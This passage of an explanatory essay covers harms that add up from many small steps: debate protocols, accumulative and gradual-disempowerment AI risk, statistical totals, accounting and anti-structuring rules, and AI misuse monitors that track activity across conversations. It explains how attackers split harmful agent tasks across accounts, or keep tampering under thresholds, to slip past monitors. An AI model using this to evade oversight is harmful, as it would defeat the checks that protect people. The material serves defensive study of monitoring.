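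Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives a probability for each and does not have to find the false one. The prover then argues that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the example above, the estimator can answer 99.9% for every step, which implies a probability of 37% for the conclusion, and a prover that does not know where the mistake is has no good way to choose which probability to dispute.

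They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The most important assumption is stability: small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. The 1,000-step argument is not stable. If each step is 99.8% likely to be right instead of 99.9%, the probability that the whole argument is right falls from 37% to about 14%. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument, and for some true claims it may not have one. The proof also concerns an idealised game, so it doesn't show how well AI systems would play after training.

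### Harm that builds up without an attacker

The largest proposed harms of this kind need no attacker. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. In the decisive route, an advanced AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly, for example by taking control. In the accumulative route, which Kasirzadeh compares to the boiling frog, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock that it would once have survived. In her scenario, manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, economic disruption and a loss of trust worsen one another, and a major cyberattack then sets off the collapse.

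But small harms do not always accumulate, because societies also repair them. Suppose that each year AI causes one new unit of damage and people repair a tenth of the existing damage. The total levels off at about 10 units. The accumulative route therefore needs damage that arrives faster and faster or that weakens people's ability to repair it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, damage weakens repair, since people who no longer trust their institutions will find it harder to fix anything else. This is plausible, but the scenario does not establish how strong the effect would be. The harms would worsen one another as well as add up, so the scenario fits TsviBT's definition only loosely, even apart from its lack of an attacker.

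In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a different process that needs no final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, those who run the institutions have less reason to care what ordinary people want. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies could ignore its citizens more safely than one that relies on taxing their wages. Each replacement can make sense to the company or government involved, because the AI system is cheaper or better and competitors are already using one.

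The threshold here is the point at which any one replacement becomes worth resisting. People may see the whole trend and still be unable to stop it. Dagon made a similar point about TsviBT's examples, that noticing a harm is separate from fixing it. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers can spend some of its profits lobbying against rules that would protect workers.

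One objection is that people can keep their influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments are careful not to offend them. Laws and voting rights could similarly protect everyone else. The objection is serious because the argument holds only if those protections also fail. But pensioners live in states that still depend on the work of younger people, many of whom are their children or expect to draw a pension themselves. No modern state has yet had to decide how to treat its citizens when it needed hardly any of them to work.

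## How such attacks can be detected and prevented

The obvious defence against a sum-threshold attack is to keep a total. In TsviBT's example, a go-between secretly adds 1 to each of the 100 numbers that Alice sends Bob, so a change that is hard to notice in any single number raises the total by 100.

### What a total can detect

Suppose the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than 1. Bob knows roughly what the numbers should be and sets an alarm for any number that is at least 4 too high. An honest message sets it off about 0.3% of the time. The go-between's message sets it off about 13% of the time, so the go-between usually goes undetected.

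Now suppose Bob adds up all 100 deviations, as the reader quiet_NaN suggested. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is only 10, the square root of 100. The go-between's additions are all in the same direction and total 100, ten standard deviations more than Bob expects. Bob could set an alarm at 30. About one in 740 unaltered messages would set it off, and it would still catch practically every message altered in this way.

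The go-between can respond by adding less. To keep the shift in the sum within two standard deviations, the go-between can add only 20 in total, or 0.2 to each of the 100 numbers. With 10,000 numbers the limit is 200, because the amount an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the number of channels. Having 100 times as many channels therefore lets an attacker hide ten times as much from someone who checks the sum, compared with 100 times as much from someone who checks only single numbers.

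Bob gets this benefit only if he keeps a running total. If he restarts the total with each message of 100 numbers, the go-between can add 20 every time and reach 2,000 after 100 messages.

Bob also has to know the normal level. If he is wrong by 0.3, the mistake repeats in every number, and an honest message seems to contain an extra 30. The errors must also be independent. A week-long heatwave warms a frog's pan every day, so those errors do not cancel. If each pair of Bob's errors had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum would be 33 instead of 10, and the go-between's 100 would be much harder to notice.

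Someone who lacks a baseline can sometimes create one. Viliam, a reader of TsviBT's essay, suggested how Alice could do this if Bob looks annoyed whenever she mentions plums. She could bring up plums five times a day at random moments, note how he reacts, and do the same with another topic. Suppose he looks annoyed at half the mentions of plums and a fifth of the others. One day's notes wouldn't prove anything, but after ten days she would expect 25 annoyed looks for plums and 10 for the other topic, a gap that chance would rarely produce. However, she has to suspect Bob before she can start the experiment.

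Bob must also know which sum to check. As quiet_NaN pointed out, tampering tends to spread the numbers out more than noise alone would, whatever the attacker wants. Bob can test for this by adding up the squared deviations, but this test is weaker. The go-between could add 0.5 to each number, or 50 in all, and the sum of squares would stay within two standard deviations of what noise alone would produce. A defender who knows what the attacker wants can therefore detect a much smaller attack.

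A defender who does not know which sum to check can try many, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If Bob checks 1,000 different totals at three standard deviations, he can expect more than one false alarm per honest message. To get back to a false alarm in one of every 740 honest messages, he must raise the threshold for each total to about 4.7 standard deviations. That increase is tolerable, but he has to choose the totals in advance. About half the errors in an honest message are positive, and those alone add up to about 40, which would look like evidence of an attack to anyone who did not know how Bob had picked them. An accuser who decides which incidents to count after seeing them can make the same mistake about an innocent person.

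Even when an alarm is correct, Bob cannot tell which numbers the go-between changed, just as the operator of an overloaded website cannot tell which users are attacking it.

### Accounting rules that count small errors

Simon Holm, a reader who works in the auditing business but not as a financial auditor, suggested that the way auditors treat small errors is an existing defence against sum-threshold attacks. Auditors are unusually well placed to check a total because they measure everything in money and accounting rules specify what each figure should be.

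An error in a company's accounts is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The PCAOB oversees auditors of US listed companies, and its standard *AS 2810* (2010) requires them to collect the errors they find, including those left over from earlier years, and judge whether they are material both individually and in combination. Auditors may ignore clearly trivial errors, but the cut-off must be low enough that the ignored errors would not matter even when added together. If every estimate in the accounts is reasonable by itself but the estimates all lean towards higher profits, the auditor should consider whether management is biased.

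In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission objected to the common assumption that an error below 5% is immaterial. They accepted the 5% threshold as a first step but not as a substitute for judgement, and warned that small deliberate errors can be unlawful. A manager who deliberately shifts the reported profit slightly presumably believes that investors will care.

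The SEC's later *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) dealt with the problem of companies assessing each year's error separately. In its example, a company overstates a debt by $20 a year for five years. Some companies would count only the latest $20 and call it immaterial, although the total error had reached $100. Some then argued that the accumulated error should stay in the accounts permanently, because removing it all at once would distort that year's results.

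Counting the full $100 can also miss an error, one that the correction itself creates. If the company corrects everything in the fifth year, that year's expenses will be wrong by $80, because only $20 of the original error arose that year. The staff therefore asked companies to measure errors both ways and to act if either figure was material.

### A law against splitting

US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000. Someone with $45,000 could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of five days, a practice known as structuring. The Justice Department's *Structuring* explains that drug traffickers laundered money this way and that several appeals courts did not consider it a crime. Congress banned it in October 1986.

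*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a section of the U.S. Code, applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading" the report, even if the money is legal. FindLaw's text of the law gives a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth over $100,000 in a year.

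This approach requires proof of the depositor's purpose, but not proof that the deposits did harm in total. Purpose is hard to prove from the deposits alone, because a shop that takes in $9,000 a day will produce the same bank statement as a launderer. In 2013 tax agents seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and had made many deposits below the limit. The government dropped the case the following year.

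The threshold dates from 1970. Had it kept up with inflation, it would now be over $80,000, so banks report many transactions that would once have been too small. In June the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that proposed rules left the "outdated" thresholds unchanged. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that members of both parties pressed the point in July. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury is considering higher thresholds and may also take into account how long a bank has known a customer. The second idea seems promising because a long record shows the bank what is normal for that customer. A restaurant that has deposited $9,000 every Monday for ten years looks very different from a customer who began doing so last week.

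### Giving the pattern a name

Most harmful behaviour between people can't be measured in a unit like the dollar. TsviBT suggests that a shared name can help people describe the total. For example, a boss who wants to pressure an employee into sex may use hints that each have an innocent reading. This is harder if the employee knows the term "sexual harassment" and can expect other people to recognise it too.

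When Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in 1974, after a senior colleague had repeatedly harassed her, she had no term for the harassment. She applied for unemployment benefit and could only say that she had left for personal reasons, and the authorities turned her down. In 1975, women who met to support her settled on the name "sexual harassment" for what she and many of them had experienced. In 1986 the US Supreme Court accepted that harassment could break the law if it was "severe or pervasive" enough to change a victim's working conditions. A single act can qualify if it is bad enough, and the word "pervasive" allows a court to count many lesser acts together.

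Since 2015, domestic abuse law in England and Wales has made it a crime to repeatedly or continuously control or coerce a partner or family member, if this has a serious effect on the victim. The effect can be a fear of violence on at least two occasions, or alarm or distress that substantially disrupts the victim's daily life. Each act may be legal on its own, such as asking where someone has been or looking after the household's money. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew or ought to have known what the effect would be, so denying any intent to cause it is not enough to avoid conviction.

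The victim still has to describe enough incidents to establish the pattern, and the defendant can dispute them one by one. But if the court has a name for the whole course of conduct, it has a reason to hear about the twentieth incident even after finding the first one trivial.

### Summarising what one user does

An AI company can see every request its customers send, but a safety check that judges each conversation on its own makes little use of this. In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that let Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. A single request to click a button looks the same whether the user is testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by generating thousands of false clicks.

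Adding up suspicion scores would not help much here, because each click should score close to zero, and even a thousand such scores add up to very little. Anthropic's researchers therefore kept a description of each interaction instead of only a score, as explained in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025).

A language model first briefly summarizes what the user wanted and what happened in each interaction, which may be as long as a book. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into one request to the model, which writes a report on the overall pattern, usually across one user's interactions. The report rates the possible harm and points to typical examples. If it looks worrying, a staff member reads those examples and a random sample of the user's other requests, and can then warn or ban the user.

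Human reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered. Apart from the activity of people Anthropic knew were testing its defences, the worst behaviour the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam. These results are encouraging, but Sumers and colleagues do not report what share of click farms or similar schemes the method catches, and accurate summaries are needed to catch them but may not be enough.

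### Joining up requests from different accounts

A report on one user will not reveal a task that someone has divided among many accounts. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a stateful monitor, a check that remembers earlier activity, to do something similar while an attack is still under way. It works in four steps:

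1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Group.** Software turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It puts the request in the group with the most similar content, whichever account sent it, or starts a new group.
3. **Add the highest scores.** The monitor removes duplicates from the group's suspicious requests and adds up a fixed number of the highest scores.
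4. **Escalate.** If that sum passes a threshold, or if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to allow the new one.

Suppose an ordinary monitor blocks any request that scores above 0.8. It would allow five related requests that each score 0.5. A stateful monitor that adds the top five scores would get 2.5, and with a threshold of 2 it would examine the requests more closely.

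The software adds only the highest scores because some innocent subjects are very popular. Ten thousand ordinary questions about a programming language might score 0.01 each, and adding them all would give 100, far more than the total for any real attack. Grouping also saves time, since the software compares a new request with a summary of each group rather than with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

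Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated attacks. In each, one AI model divided a cybersecurity exercise among other models that did not know its purpose. The researchers hid the attacks among records of innocent work by AI systems, for example by mixing 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 innocent ones, and repeated the test five times with new innocent conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of innocent conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

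| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single-conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single-conversation, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

With 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught about 11 more attacks in every 100 than the single-conversation monitor, without disturbing more innocent users. When both were set to catch 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor raised fewer than half as many false alarms. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters because most of a cyberattack's damage comes in its later stages.

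Brown and colleagues then had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to try variations of the same approach, even when they change accounts, so the monitor had several related attempts to analyze where a single-conversation monitor would have had one. Both monitors relied on a small model from April 2025, and a newer one might do better. But the attacks were simulated and all involved cybersecurity, so the figures may not apply to click farms or campaigns to copy a model.

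### What it costs to add things up

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor wrongly refuses something in 14,700 of every million innocent conversations. At the stricter setting, it does so in 43,000. Many of the people affected would probably be programmers and security staff, whose legitimate work most resembles an attack.

Harmful conversations may also be much rarer in practice than in the test. If there were only 100 for every million innocent ones, more than 99% of a monitor's flags would be wrong even if it caught all 100. A company could reasonably use such a flag to refuse a request or start a review, but not to ban someone. Brown and colleagues found that the stateful monitor's advantage shrank but did not disappear as the number of innocent conversations grew.

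Some of the errors come from how long the monitor remembers requests. During the two months of testing, the monitor flagged innocent users because ambiguous requests stayed in a group for too long, and Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce this. A shorter memory would cause fewer of these mistakes, but it would also give a patient attacker the same advantage that the go-between gets when Bob starts a fresh total for each message.

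A monitor that tracks activity across conversations must also store what people write and compare it with what strangers write. Anthropic restricts access to its summaries just as it does to the original conversations, and only its safeguards team uses the system. Sumers and colleagues argue that summaries can limit human reading to cases that look harmful, whereas having people search through unflagged conversations would raise privacy concerns. This is an advantage over unrestricted human review, but a model still summarises everything innocent users do.

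*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such defences depend on knowing which requests belong together, and that stronger identity checks reduce users' access and privacy. A company that asked every customer for a passport could more easily add up what each person did, but it would also turn away people who have no passport or who have good reasons to remain anonymous.
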